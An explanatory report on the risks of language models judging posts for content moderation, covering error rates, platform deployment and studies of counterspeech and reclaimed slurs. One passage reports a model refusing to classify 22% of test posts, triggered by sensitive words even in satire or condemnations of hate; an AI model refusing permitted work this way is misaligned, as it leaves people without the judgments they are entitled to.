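# Risks of using language models to judge posts in content moderation and online safety

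## How language models came to judge posts

Content moderation means deciding whether posts or accounts break a platform's rules, and acting on the decision. Social media companies have done it on a mass scale for about twenty years. Software scans everything, and people, many of them contractors, review what the software or other users flag. Platforms are now giving much of the human reviewers' work to large language models. These programs, which include the models behind ChatGPT and Gemini, are trained on huge amounts of text and can follow written instructions and answer in words.

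*CoPE* (Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues, 2025) describes how platforms earn very little on each post but have to make an enormous number of moderation decisions. Thousands of reviewers must reach the same verdict on the same post, so companies write their rules as precise codes and largely forbid frontline staff to use discretion. Language models seem well suited to this job because they can follow written instructions, and the job consists of applying a written code to short texts millions of times.

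The risk of using a language model to judge posts depends on how often it is wrong, and about whom. A model can remove a post that the rules allow, such as a woman's account of the abuse someone shouted at her. It can also leave up a hateful post whose author deliberately avoided slurs. People make both mistakes too, and so did the older software.

### One post, from upload to appeal

TikTok's automated systems check each video's keywords, images, title, description and audio before anyone can watch it, according to the company's *Terms of Service Report* (2026), filed with California's attorney general on 1 April. The video goes up if the systems find no possible violation. Otherwise, they pass it to TikTok's staff or, where confidence is high, remove it immediately.

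A video that passes this check may still be reviewed again if another user reports it. If it becomes popular, the system may send it to a human moderator for that reason alone.

Removal is the best-known action, but TikTok can also leave the video up and keep it out of the For You feed, its stream of recommended videos, or make it harder to find in search. It can warn the account's owner, temporarily switch off features such as direct messages, or ban the account. It reports child sexual exploitation to a US clearing house and tells the police about specific, credible and imminent threats to life. When TikTok removes something, it tells the user why and offers an appeal, which a human moderator reviews.

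European law requires large platforms to file a short public record of such decisions. On 18 May 2026, TikTok removed a piece of text in 29 European countries, on the day it was posted, for breaking the rule on harassment and bullying. TikTok's *Statement of reason details* (2026) lists the detection as automated and the decision as "Fully automated". No user had complained. Another TikTok *Statement of reason details* (2026) describes a removal on the same day, under the same rule, that followed a user's report.

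The May record is hard to reconcile with the California filing, in which TikTok wrote that it removes posts automatically when violations are "most clear-cut". It gave nudity and youth safety as examples, and named harassment among the subjects that need a moderator to understand the context. The rule in the May case calls for a distinction that is not clear-cut, because it exempts "non-harassing counterspeech", meaning replies that answer or condemn abuse without adding to it. The filing covers the second half of 2025, so TikTok's practice may have changed by May. The text that TikTok removed is missing from the public record, so an outsider cannot check whether the decision was right.

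### Counting the mistakes

A *false positive* is a permitted post judged to be a violation. A *false negative* is a violating post judged to be permitted. Take an invented batch of 10,000 posts, of which 200 break the rules, and a system that produces these verdicts:

| | Judged a violation | Judged permitted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaks the rules | 150 | 50 (false negatives) | 200 |
| Permitted | 196 (false positives) | 9,604 | 9,800 |

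The false positive rate is the share of permitted posts that the system gets wrong, which is 196 of 9,800, or 2%. The false negative rate is the share of violations that it misses, which is 50 of 200, or 25%. Even with a 2% false positive rate, 196 of the 346 posts that the system marked as violations (the first column) broke no rule. Its *precision*, the share of posts marked as violations that are violations, is only 43%.

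The reason is *prevalence*, the share of all posts that are violations, which is 2% in this batch. When nearly all posts are permitted, even a small error rate on them means that many are wrongly judged to be violations.

Many systems give a score instead of a yes or no, and the platform picks a *threshold*, the score above which it treats a post as a violation. Suppose the platform in the example raises its threshold, and the system now catches 90 violations and wrongly marks 49 permitted posts. Precision rises to 65%, but 110 of the 200 violations stay up. No threshold removes both kinds of error, so the company has to decide which kind it would rather have. Large platforms commonly make this choice less stark by using the score to sort posts. They act automatically on the confident cases and send the doubtful ones to people.

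In its EU report for the second half of 2025, TikTok said that automated systems acted on 93.8% of violating content without prior human review, and that 97.6% of those decisions later proved accurate, according to Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok EU users reach 178 million*. The second figure is close to a precision, so it does not measure how many violations TikTok missed. TikTok counted about 112 million removals, a total that included comments for the first time, according to Global Dating Insights. If the other 2.4% of automated decisions were all mistakes, TikTok wrongfully removed about 2.5 million items in six months. The figures cover all kinds of automation, from spam filters up, with no separate count for language models.

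### Three kinds of machine verdict

The earliest automated moderation matched posts against lists of banned words or digital fingerprints of known images. Later systems used *classifiers*, programs that learn from thousands of examples labelled by people and then give each new post a number. The best-known public classifier, Google's Perspective API, scores comments from 0 to 1 for qualities such as toxicity, though Google is now retiring it.

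The classifier's input doesn't include the platform's rules, so it learns them only from the labels that people gave the training examples. If the company changes a rule, somebody has to label new examples and train the classifier again. Platforms often keep a separate classifier for each policy, as Chakrabarti and Willner's team point out, which multiplies the work.

*Guard models* are language models trained specifically to label text as permitted or harmful. WildGuard, from the research institute Ai2, returns a yes-or-no verdict on whether a text is harmful. Llama Guard, from Meta, returns "safe" or "unsafe", and recent versions add the category of harm. OpenAI's moderation service returns a verdict and a confidence score for each category on its list. Because these systems start from a model that has already learned a great deal about language, they should handle unfamiliar phrasing better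 than a classifier does. But most still use a list of harms that the developer fixed in advance. Developers built several guard models, including Llama Guard, to screen conversations with chatbots, and Chakrabarti and colleagues caution that such models may not suit posts on a social platform.

In the third technique, *policy-as-prompt*, a developer gives a language model the written rules as instructions, along with a post to apply them to. The model returns a label, often with an explanation. The developer can use a general-purpose model or one built for this task, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, which works through whatever policy the developer supplies and returns a decision with its reasons.

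An invented example shows the mechanics. A football forum has this rule:

> Remove posts that threaten violence against a person or group. Talk about sport, games and fiction is allowed.

A fan writes:

> We are going to murder Leeds on Saturday.

The forum's software combines the rule, the post and a line about how to format the answer into one text and sends it to the model. The model generates something like "Permitted: the post is about a football match, which the rule allows." The software finds the word "Permitted" and leaves the post up. A classifier would have received only the fan's eight words, including "murder", and returned a number.

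If a website for primary schools uses the same model with a rule that ends "This includes jokes and talk about sport," the same post should come down. The platform only has to edit a sentence, without labelling new examples or retraining the model. Neumann, Turk and colleagues (2026), in *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT*, identify this as the main appeal of the method. They add that it is not quite as fast as it seems, because a careful platform still has to draft the new wording and test it before use. Small changes in wording can also alter verdicts in ways that nobody intended. The model's explanation is also generated text, and it may not describe what led the model to its label.

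The line between the second and third techniques is blurry. Llama Guard takes its list of harms as part of its input, so a developer can edit the list. Google's ShieldGemma has a guideline in its prompt, which makes it look like policy-as-prompt, but *CoPE* classes it with the models whose policies are fixed. The practical test is whether a model follows a rule that differs from the ones it was trained on, or still applies the definition of harm it learned in training.

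CoPE is a small model meant to pass that test. Its makers trained it with Contradictory Example Training, a method intended to make it interpret the policy it is given instead of memorising one. They report that it matches or beats far larger models across seven areas of harm. The two lead authors work at Zentropi, the company that built it, so they have an interest in how it compares with its rivals.

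Their account of costs is still useful. A call to a large general-purpose model can cost cents, which is too expensive for a platform that makes billions of decisions a day. They also estimate that a model that takes longer than 100 milliseconds cannot screen posts before publication without annoying users. CoPE, at "sub-200ms", may also be too slow. Cost and speed matter much less once a flagged post is waiting in a queue for a person to review. The largest known deployment of language models has been in that queue.

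### How far deployment has gone

In March 2026 Meta (2026), the owner of Facebook and Instagram, announced that it would use "more advanced AI systems" to enforce its rules and rely less on outside contractors. It promised to deploy each system only after it had consistently outperformed existing methods, and expected the change to take "the next few years". It said people would still play a key role in the most serious decisions, such as appeals against disabled accounts and reports to law enforcement. The announcement did not use the words "language model", but Bloomberg Law's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) described the new tools as "built on large language models". Engadget's *Meta will move away from human content moderators* noted that Meta did not say how many jobs were at stake. Meta employs thousands of contractors to review what its software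 and users flag.

By June, language models had replaced human reviewers for about half of Meta's review requests, and the company was aiming for 90% or more in some categories by the end of 2026. The *Financial Times* reported these figures, and Wallace (2026) repeated them in *Fortune* on 3 November in *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings. It's automating more anyway*. The *Financial Times* had spoken to four unnamed people with knowledge of the plans, according to 凤凰网科技's *Meta被曝使用AI取代人工审核员 大模型已接管50%请求* (2026), a Chinese summary of its story.

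"Half of review requests" means that language models now settle about half of the cases that a person would have reviewed a year or two earlier. Most posts never become review requests, so the figure does not mean that the models decide half of everything on Facebook.

Heise's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026) reports that Meta first used Google's Gemini for moderation and then told staff to switch to Muse Spark, its own model. The models learned partly from past decisions on appeals by the human reviewers they were replacing, presumably including those reviewers' mistakes. Informants put the savings in the billions of dollars and called them the main motive. Meta denies that, and says its models make fewer errors than its reviewers.

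Some Meta employees think the rollout has gone too fast, and in late November several of them described the results to the *Guardian*. *Meta Insiders Concerned Over A.I. Content Moderation Push* (Heer, 2026) quotes one who spoke of "skeleton teams", some of which had lost half or two-thirds of their staff. *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) includes Meta's reply that it "began experimenting" with the new systems earlier in the year. That wording understates their use, since they had reportedly taken over half of the review queue five months before.

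TikTok has disclosed less. Its April filing mentions language models near the end of a list of technologies, where the company says it is "starting to use" them. The filing gives one concrete use, in which a model that can process video extracts factual claims and moderators check them for misinformation, so the model assists human reviewers rather than making the final decision. The company's direction was clearer by 12 November, when Elton (2026), in *TikTok is cutting human moderators in favour of AI*, reported on job losses amid a pivot to "AI-first moderation".

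Little information is available about the other large platforms. *US Election Platform Preparedness 2026* (2026), by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), which researches extremism and disinformation, assessed Facebook, Instagram, X, YouTube, Snapchat and TikTok before the November midterms. It found that the platforms had disclosed little about how their AI systems work and are tested, or how far those systems have replaced human oversight. Researchers in the United States get access only if a company volunteers it.

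This makes general statements about adoption unreliable. At a conference in late summer 2026, Neumann and colleagues described language models as not yet widely deployed on their own in moderation because of their cost, their biases and their weaker performance outside English. That was already out of date for Meta, and outsiders cannot tell whether it was true of most other companies.

Disclosure laws have helped only a little. California's requires social media companies to report on their moderation twice a year, with penalties of up to $15,000 a day, according to the California Attorney General's *AB 587* page. But X sued, and the federal courts found the parts about categories of content unconstitutional, so TikTok left those parts out. Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's content decisions, has asked for more disclosure. Its co-chairs, Aswad, Carozza and colleagues, responded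 to the March announcement within about a week in *Meta's Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*. They welcomed the possible gains, including fewer wrongful removals and better coverage of neglected languages, and urged Meta to publish its test results, including how the models perform across cultures and in conflict zones.

Platforms seldom reveal which individual decisions a language model made. The explanation for the May removal in Europe refers to "automated measures", which could mean a language model or a list of banned words.

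## Posts that quote hate in order to oppose it

People who respond to hate speech often have to repeat some of it. TikTok's exemption for non-harassing counterspeech allows this, but a model can apply the exemption only if it identifies the offensive words in a post as someone else's.

### Use and mention

Philosophers have long distinguished using a word from mentioning it. The writer of "Bananas have a peel" uses the word "bananas" to talk about fruit, while the writer of "Dan said 'Bananas'" mentions it to report what Dan said. *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) takes a stricter definition from linguistics, in which a word or phrase is a mention if it refers to a property of itself, such as its spelling. In counterspeech, that property is usually who said the words or whether anyone should say them.

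A mention doesn't tell you what the writer thinks. A news report mentions a slogan without approving or condemning it. Someone who quotes a hateful line and adds "wise words" has mentioned it and endorsed it at once. Irony is harder to place. A person who writes "Sure, and the refugees stole my left sock too" appears to use every word in the normal way, and means the opposite. Dan Sperber and Deirdre Wilson argued in 1981 that irony is really a kind of mention, in which the speaker echoes a view to mock it, but even if they are right, nothing on the page marks the echo. (Reclaimed slurs are a separate problem, because there the speaker does use the word, without contempt.)

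So a moderator has to work out whose words these are and also what the poster is doing with them. Some hard cases show why the first question isn't enough. Take an invented post by a victim of abuse:

> Man on the 43 bus this morning: go back to your own country. I was born here.

Some posts quote hate in order to oppose it but never explicitly condemn it. These posts mention hateful language rather than use it, and a platform should leave them up, but a model that looks for condemnation won't find any.

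Suppose a journalist writes, "Marchers outside the town hall chanted 'Migrants out'." This is also a mention, and it offers no opinion, as is normal in reporting. If the organiser of the march posts the same sentence with a proud photograph, it becomes publicity. Both posts are mentions under the definition, and software that sends the model only the text will also treat them the same way.

Quotation marks are little help in identifying these posts, because people online often leave them out. One reply that Gligorić and colleagues studied begins, "The charge that Jews are born greedy arises from medieval stereotypes", using "the charge that" instead of quotation marks to show that the claim is someone else's.

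The hardest case for the definition is a bigot who claims only to be quoting, as in "Not my words, but a guy at work says Muslims are vermin. Just putting it out there." This post counts as a mention, but that is no reason to leave it up. Gligorić and colleagues accept that people can hide their real intention this way. In *To Jev or Not?*, a test of hate-speech detection systems, Paschalides, Pallis and Dikaiakos (2026) wrote instructions that handle the problem about as well as a written rule can. One version gives quotations no automatic exemption if the result is still abusive. Under another, the model must infer endorsement from the whole post and not from a slur alone. Two careful moderators could still disagree about the example post under these instructions.

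### Why shared words mislead a model

Suppose a simple classifier gives each word a score, adds up the scores and flags any post with a total above 2. It has learned a score of 1 for "Jews" and 2 for "greedy", because both often appear in posts that people labelled hateful, and −0.5 for "stereotypes". The hateful original, "Jews are born greedy", scores 3. The reply repeats those words and adds "stereotypes", so it scores 2.5 and is flagged too. The phrase "the charge that" reverses the meaning, but its words score 0 because they appear in all sorts of posts.

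Language models process each word in the context of the others, so they can in principle recognize how a phrase like "the charge that" changes the meaning of the rest of the sentence. But if nearly every training example that contains a certain phrase is hateful, the phrase alone is a good predictor of hate, and a model can learn to rely on it. Ng, Kumaresan and colleagues (2026) call this a lexical shortcut in *SEAHateCheck*. They found a similar weakness with negation, where a post uses "not" to negate a hateful statement.

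Training labels can make this worse. Researchers often collect posts by searching for words associated with hate, then ask people whether each post *contains* rude or hateful language. People who take that question literally should answer yes for a post that quotes abuse, even if the post opposes it. A model trained on their answers learns to treat such posts as abusive.

### The 2024 test

Gligorić and colleagues at Stanford built their test from pairs of harmful statements and replies. Experts wrote the replies to hate speech. Some of the replies to misinformation were real social media posts, and people recruited for the task wrote the rest. Across 1,826 pairs, the longest run of words that a reply shared with the statement it answered averaged 3.4 words.

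The team set two tasks. In the first, a model saw a single text and decided whether it used harmful language or mentioned it. In the second, the model decided whether the text was hate speech (or misinformation), which is closer to what a platform would ask. Three OpenAI models did both tasks, with a definition of each class and no examples. For the second task the team added older classifiers, including Google's Perspective. These are the results for hate speech:

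| System | Took a mention for a use | Labelled the reply hateful | Missed the hateful original |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 20.0% | 8.9% | 20.0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 6.8% | 11.1% | 22.2% |
| GPT-3.5 Instruct | 18.0% | 25.6% | 13.3% |
| RoBERTa hate-speech classifier | not tested | 17.8% | 26.7% |
| Perspective (toxicity score) | not tested | 20.0% | 36.7% |
| ToxiGen HateBERT | not tested | 24.4% | 77.8% |

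GPT-4 had the lowest average error but still labelled 8.9% of the replies hateful. On misinformation, it mistook mentioning a claim for asserting it in 23.4% of replies, and labelled 10.2% of replies misinformation. The hate-speech test was small, however. The paper's figures fit a set of 90 replies, of which GPT-4 would have mislabelled eight, and the reported margin of error is five percentage points either way.

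Across the pooled hate and misinformation replies, GPT-4 wrongly flagged 15.8% of those where it had misread the mention and 4.5% of those where it had read it correctly. This strong association doesn't show that misreading the mention causes the wrong flag, because a confusing reply could cause both errors. GPT-3.5 Turbo's results also don't fit a causal explanation well, since it misread far fewer mentions than GPT-4 and yet called more of the replies hateful.

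GPT-4's error rate varied with the group a reply defended. It wrongly flagged 12.2% of replies to hate against Jewish people, 4.8% for Muslims and 1.2% for women. Quotation marks seemed to make errors more likely, though they ought to help. GPT-4 flagged 25% of replies to misinformation that had them and 9.8% of those that didn't. The team thinks this is because people tend to quote word for word when the original is especially nasty.

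The researchers reduced these errors with a longer prompt. They defined use and mention, and told the model that mentioning hateful language does not make a text hateful. They included worked examples that settled whether the language was used or mentioned before giving a verdict. They also asked the model to think step by step before answering. With this prompt, GPT-4's false positive rate fell from 8.9% to 1.6% on the hate-speech replies and from 10.2% to 4.2% on misinformation. The examples alone, or the definition and instruction alone, reduced the hate-speech rate to about 5%.

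With the longer prompt, GPT-4 also caught slightly fewer of the original hateful posts, 77.6% instead of 80.0%. It therefore wrongly flags about 73 fewer of every 1,000 replies, but misses about 24 more of every 1,000 hateful posts. If a platform has over three times as many hateful posts as replies that quote them, the additional hateful posts it misses will outnumber the replies it no longer wrongly flags. A platform should find out this ratio before choosing the longer prompt, though it might still want that prompt if the ratio is higher. Step-by-step reasoning also adds time and cost to every post.

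### Whether newer models still make the mistake

None of the later tests described below reuses the Stanford replies, so the trend has to be inferred from different material. Much of that material comes from HateCheck, a 2021 collection of short test sentences, or from versions of it in other languages. The HateCheck sentences are sorted into 29 types, some of which are counterspeech.

Small open models did very badly. In *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions*, Melis, Lapesa and Assenmacher (2025) tested three of them on sentences like "If you say 'I hate gay people,' then you are a bigot!" The 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3 misclassified 93.75% of these, though it was the best of the three overall, ahead of Mistral and Google's Flan-T5. That error rate is far above GPT-4's from a year earlier, so knowing the date of a test is of little use without also knowing the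 size of the model. The sentences are also blunter than the Stanford replies and repeat the hateful statement in full.

Melis and colleagues also tried a prompt whose definition of hate speech made an exception for posts that are offensive but not hateful. With this exception, Mistral's error rate on permitted posts that look hateful, a group that includes counterspeech, was 23.3%, compared with 34.8% when the prompt had no definition. However, its overall score fell because it missed more real hate.

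Bigger models had trouble too, at least outside English. Ng and colleagues tested OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini, DeepSeek and nine open models in eight languages and varieties used in Southeast Asia. Before any extra training, the models did worst on posts that quote or refer to hate in order to condemn it. The paper reports this for the models as a group, so o3, which had the best overall scores, may have done better than the rest. Extra training on labelled posts helped the open models, but several still did worse than chance on counterspeech, probably because their training data contained so little of it.

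The most encouraging result is from October 2026. Paschalides and colleagues ran two recent OpenAI models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna, on 3,728 English sentences from HateCheck. The models scored 0.976 and 0.974 on macro-F1, which weights the hateful and permitted classes equally and has a maximum of 1. Sol's score means it made fewer than 80 mistakes. Even if all of them were permitted sentences wrongly flagged as hateful, Sol's false positive rate would be under 7%.

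The paper gives no separate score for counterspeech, so the remaining mistakes could be concentrated there. HateCheck has been public for years and may have been in the models' training data. The prompt also included an instruction to judge counterspeech by its meaning, which was part of the 2024 remedy. Still, the mistake has very probably become rarer in the strongest models in English. Platforms that run cheaper models can't assume the same, since two of the small systems in the test, Laya and Decider, scored 0.70 and 0.73. Sol took about 1.4 seconds per text, which is fast enough for a review queue but much too slow for screening posts before they appear.

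Asking separately whether a post only mentions hate doesn't reliably fix the problem either. On another set of texts, Paschalides and colleagues split the verdict into several questions, including whether the text expressed the hostility or only reported or rejected it. Sol's score barely changed. The share of hateful texts that Laya caught fell from 55% to 28%, most often because it classified the hostility as unintended.

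Sometimes a model refuses to give a verdict. In *More Than Sum of Its Parts* (2026), a test on posts that combine images and text, GPT-5 refused to classify 22% of the samples. Sensitive words or images often triggered a refusal even when the post was satire or condemned the hate. Refusals fell to 6.5% in a different set-up, where one component generates an argument for the innocent reading and the task becomes judging the post. The software in the football forum example looks for the word "Permitted", which a refusal would not contain. If the developer has set it to hide a post when that word is missing, every refusal on counterspeech becomes a false positive.

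Wrongful flags on quoted hate are probably less of a problem on a real platform than the special tests suggest. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) evaluated detection systems, including GPT-5.1, on real tweets and found too many false positives or too much missed hate in every language. The main source of the false positives was offensive posts that attacked no protected group, so plain swearing seems to cause more wrongful flags than quoted hate does. But the errors on quoted hate are concentrated among the small number of people who spend their time answering it.

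### Whether removing the replies harms the people they defend

Gligorić and colleagues warn that removing counterspeech risks censoring the people whom harmful language already affects most. Their argument is roughly that members of a targeted group and their allies have the most reason to answer hate, and they often quote it when they do. A model that reacts to the quoted words removes their answers, and they may end up with penalties on their accounts. If the model also misses the original post, perhaps because its writer avoided slurs, the abuse stays up unanswered.

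Part of the case rests on the idea that answering hate reduces it. In its review of the research, the Dangerous Speech Project (2024) noted that some platform executives promote counterspeech as a way to reduce hate but cite no evidence that it works.

There is some evidence that counterspeech can lead people to delete hateful posts. *Counterspeech encouraging users to adopt the perspective of minority groups* (Gennaro, Derksen and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised experiment on the senders of 2,102 xenophobic tweets in the United States. Accounts run by the researchers replied publicly to some senders within 24 hours and didn't reply to others. Without a reply, 5.1% of senders deleted the tweet, compared with 8.7% when the reply asked them to consider the other side's experience. Tweets averaged about 2.0 likes without a reply and 0.9 with that reply, but this overstates the effect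 on onlookers because the researchers counted deleted tweets as having no likes. The difference in likes is also not significant by the usual standard after correcting for testing several outcomes.

The replies had no clear effect on what the people who received them posted afterwards. Over the next four weeks, a smaller share of their tweets was xenophobic than in the control group, but the difference could easily be due to chance. They wrote 418 responses to the researchers' accounts, of which 13 were apologetic and 180 repeated the xenophobia or attacked the account.

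Other studies have mixed results. *Collective moderation of hate, toxicity, and extremity in online discussions* examined more than 130,000 German Twitter discussions and found the least hate after plain opinions without insults, even when those opinions weren't factual. The study was observational, so calmer conversations may simply attract calmer replies. USC Viterbi's *The Surprising Ineffectiveness of Countering Hate Speech on Reddit* (2024) reports that polite counterspeech did not work as researchers expected on newcomers to hateful Reddit communities. *Echoes of Discord* (2025), also about Reddit, warns that a reply can bring the hateful poster back with more hate.

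The largest experiment provides little evidence about replies that quote hate, because it tested video advertisements sent out in advance rather than replies to posts. Jahani, Kolic and colleagues (2026), in *Celebrity messages reduce online hate and limit its spread*, assigned 73,136 X users in Nigeria to receive either videos of celebrities promoting good relations between ethnic groups or no videos. Hate posts fell by 2.5% in the group assigned to the videos, and by an estimated 5.5% among people who actually received one. Total posting also fell by 4.6%, so some of the drop in hate posts may be due to people posting less.

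So the premise holds only weakly. A good reply gets a few more hateful posts deleted and may reduce the approval they receive, but there is little sign that it reforms the people who wrote them. An article in Schweizer Monat argues that counterspeech is more valuable for its influence on public debate than for converting committed haters, which was never its most achievable goal. The case against removing replies doesn't depend entirely on these effects, because a reply that breaks no rule should stay up whether or not it changes anyone's mind.

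A platform could object that quoting hateful words keeps them in circulation, especially after it has removed the original post. This objection is reasonable for slurs, since a reply can usually describe a slur without repeating it. The platform could write a rule against quoting slurs, so that users would know what is allowed. But the rule would work badly for victims describing their own abuse, because the exact words are the evidence.

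Models may also most often misjudge the replies most worth keeping. In the experiment by Gennaro and colleagues, simple disapproval was less effective than an appeal to the other side's experience, though the difference was too small to be sure of. Gligorić and colleagues found that models were more accurate on replies that rejected a claim loudly, in words like "fake" and "lies", than on subtler ones. They measured this only on misinformation, and there was an exception, since "wrong" was more common in the replies that GPT-4 misread. If the pattern holds for hate speech too, gentle replies are the most likely to be removed.

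## Reclaimed slurs and dialect

A *reclaimed slur* is a word that others have used against a group and that members of the group use among themselves without contempt, as many LGBTQ people do with "queer". They are speaking for themselves, unlike people who quote someone else's hateful words in order to answer them.

*IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (Chance, Pattichis and colleagues, 2026) uses the philosopher Robin Jeshion's distinction between two kinds of reclamation. In pride reclamation, members of a group present the word as an acceptable name for the group, as with "queer". In insular reclamation, the word expresses closeness between members, who still consider it unacceptable as a name for the group. The n-word is the standard example. A platform can deal with the first kind by no longer treating the word as a slur. The second kind is harder because whether the word is abusive depends on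 who says it.

### Two identical posts

Often the rest of the sentence shows how the speaker means the word. HateCheck, the collection of test sentences, includes "We fought hard for queer rights" and "That's only natural for a queer like you." Few readers would confuse them. But suppose two people post this sentence on the same evening:

> The queers have taken over the Red Lion again.

Two people post from a pub. One is a lesbian at quiz night with her friends, and the other is a man at the bar who wants them to leave. The platform doesn't know who either of them is and sends only the text to its model.

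The model gets the same input for both posts, so apart from random variation it will give both the same verdict, and one of those verdicts will be wrong. A bigger model or better training wouldn't help, because the text doesn't contain the fact that distinguishes the two posts. If 70% of the people who post this sentence are friends of the group, the most accurate policy is to leave every copy up, which is wrong 30% of the time. A platform more concerned about abuse might remove every copy and be wrong 70% of the time.

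Dorn, Morstatter and colleagues (2024), in *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias*, tested how much judgments of harm depend on who is speaking. They took tweets by people who list non-binary pronouns in their profiles and turned them into 109 templates with a gap where the slur had been. They filled each gap with different slurs, from "queer" to much harsher words. Six transgender and non-binary annotators rated the results twice, first supposing that the author belonged to the group the slur targets and then that the author did not. They judged 15.5% of the texts harmful when the author was an insider and 82.4% when the author was an outsider.

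Part of that gap came from the definition of harm the annotators used, because nine of its eleven criteria applied only to outsiders. Still, people who know these communities clearly judge many texts differently when they imagine a different author.

Real posts also tend to contain more clues about the author than the pub example. One template reads in part "some of us are actually really dumb", and the word "us" indicates that the author is an insider. Annotators agreed that about 60% of the texts clearly came from an insider. The share is probably lower across a whole platform, since all of these tweets came from people who had made their gender identity public.

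The models of the time made poor use of the clues. Dorn and colleagues tested GPT-3.5, Llama 2, Mistral and two older classifiers on the 464 texts with clear signs of an insider author. They scored each system with *F1*, which combines precision (P) and *recall* (R), the share of the harmful posts that the system catches, as 2PR/(P + R). No system scored above 0.24 on this measure, where a perfect score is 1.

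That number makes the models look slightly worse than they were. The paper's figures are consistent with a set of only about 15 harmful texts in 464, and precision falls when harmful texts are so rare. The false positive rate, which can be estimated from the same figures, is more informative. With a plain prompt, GPT-3.5 wrongly flagged around 60% of the harmless texts, which is still very bad.

### Telling the model who is speaking

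Adding the missing fact to the prompt helps, at least when someone supplies it correctly. Dorn and colleagues added a sentence stating that a member of the group had written the post. GPT-3.5's F1 on the clear insider texts rose only from 0.10 to 0.13, but its false positive rate fell from around 60% to around 35%, by the same rough calculation. The sentence alone had no apparent effect on Llama 2, but that model's rate fell from about 45% to about 15% when the prompt also contained four worked examples with reasoning.

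Platforms are usually advised to get this information from the user's profile. In a contest called MultiPRIDE, nineteen teams built systems to detect reclaimed LGBTQ slurs in Italian, Spanish and English posts, and could use the users' biographies for Italian and Spanish. Ferrando, Draetta and colleagues (2026), in *MultiPRIDE at EVALITA 2026*, expected the biographies to help. In 24 cases, a team or the organisers' own baseline ran both with and without biographies, and scores were lower with them in 15. The largest gain was about 0.03 and the largest loss about 0.15. Teams blamed biographies like "Music lover" or "Madrid", which don't indicate whether the user is gay.

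Tedeschini and Fasulo (2026), in *AIWizards at MULTIPRIDE*, first trained a model to estimate from tweets and biographies how likely each author was to be LGBTQ, then used that estimate to help judge whether the slur was reclaimed. Their system scored slightly below the organisers' baseline in both languages.

To know whether a slur was reclaimed, a platform would need a record, or a guess, of the race, sexuality or gender identity of everyone who used one. In some countries people could be imprisoned because of such a list, and anywhere it could out someone who has told only a few friends. For this reason, Chance and colleagues refuse to support predicting posters' identities, which they describe as support for surveillance.

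Asking users to declare their identity removes the need to guess it, but they still risk being moderated unfairly. One person Chance and colleagues interviewed believed that Facebook had removed their Marketplace account because their biography contained the word "trans". Declarations are also easy to fake. If a rainbow flag in a profile protected people from moderation, the man at the bar could add one in a few seconds.

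A speaker who truthfully says they belong to the group a slur targets may still use it to cause harm. A gay man, for example, can use a slur to humiliate another gay man. Dorn's annotators found 15.5% of the texts harmful when they assumed a member of the targeted group had written them, most often when the writer used the slur to label someone else.

A yes-or-no field also oversimplifies group membership. A trans person interviewed by Chance and colleagues said they did not reclaim the f-word (the slur for gay men) because they thought of it as belonging to gay men who aren't trans.

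Groups often disagree about whether anyone should use a slur. *Using LLMs to Moderate Content* (Boicel, 2024) gives the example of The Slants, an Asian American rock band that won the right to register its name as a trademark at the US Supreme Court, though many Asian American organisations still objected to the name. The paper also describes an Instagram post about Arabic slurs for gay and effeminate men. Meta removed the post, its Oversight Board reversed the decision, and the argument over whether the post broke the rules lasted about a year. The people involved in those decisions had plenty of time and knew something about the poster.

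It is more promising to ask a model whom the slur is aimed at. In Chance and colleagues' data, whether the author had applied the slur to themselves was one of the features most closely linked to whether annotators would report the post. The text often shows this, without the platform having to keep information about the author. This approach wouldn't help with the post about the Red Lion.

### Three slurs and 300 posts

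*Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, November 2026) is the most detailed test of language models on this problem. It used 300 English posts that Chance and colleagues had collected earlier, with 100 each for the n-word, the f-word and the b-word (a slur for women). About half were tweets. Most of the rest came from DynaHate, a dataset of posts that people wrote to fool a classifier, so the set is harder to judge than ordinary posts.

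At least five annotators from the relevant community had judged each post. Chance and colleagues recruited them through Black in AI, Queer in AI and Women in Machine Learning. The annotators had to assume that the post's author belonged to the group and say whether the slur was used for pride reclamation, insular reclamation or neither. Chance and Chang merged the first two categories as "reclaimed" and labelled the rest "derogatory". By majority vote, about 59% of the posts were reclaimed.

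They tested four general-purpose models (GPT-4o, Llama 3, Gemma 2 and WildChat) and four built for moderation (OpenAI's moderation service, Llama Guard 3, ShieldGemma and WildGuard), with Google's older Perspective API as a baseline. They asked the systems that could follow instructions whether the slur was reclaimed or derogatory. For systems that could only classify a text as harmful or not, they counted "harmful" as "derogatory".

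They measured agreement with the annotators using *Cohen's kappa*, which corrects for the agreement that two judges would reach by luck:

> kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose the annotators label 59 of 100 posts as reclaimed, a model labels 50 as reclaimed, and their labels match on 61 posts. If the model had assigned its labels at random, about 50 would still match, because 0.59 × 0.50 + 0.41 × 0.50 = 0.50. Kappa is therefore (0.61 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50), or 0.22. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means the level of agreement expected by chance, and a negative value means less agreement than expected by chance.

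For the three slurs combined, kappa ranged from −0.10 to 0.30. Labeling every post as reclaimed would have been correct 59% of the time. Only GPT-4o and OpenAI's moderation service did better, and only when the prompt included definitions. The models did best on the b-word and worst on the n-word, for which nearly every kappa was negative and the highest, from Llama 3, was 0.04. Models built for moderation did not perform consistently better or worse than the others.

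WildGuard flagged every reclaimed post as harmful for all three slurs, and nearly every derogatory post, much as a simple ban on the three words would have. It was designed to screen requests to chatbots, not tweets. But platforms do reuse such models, and a platform that used WildGuard to moderate posts would remove every reclaimed use of these slurs it screened.

Llama Guard 3 also flagged reclaimed uses of the n-word and f-word at high rates, almost always under its category for hate. The model's written policy defines hate as content that "demeans or dehumanizes people" because of characteristics such as race. A friendly greeting between two Black men does neither, so the model misapplied its own definition.

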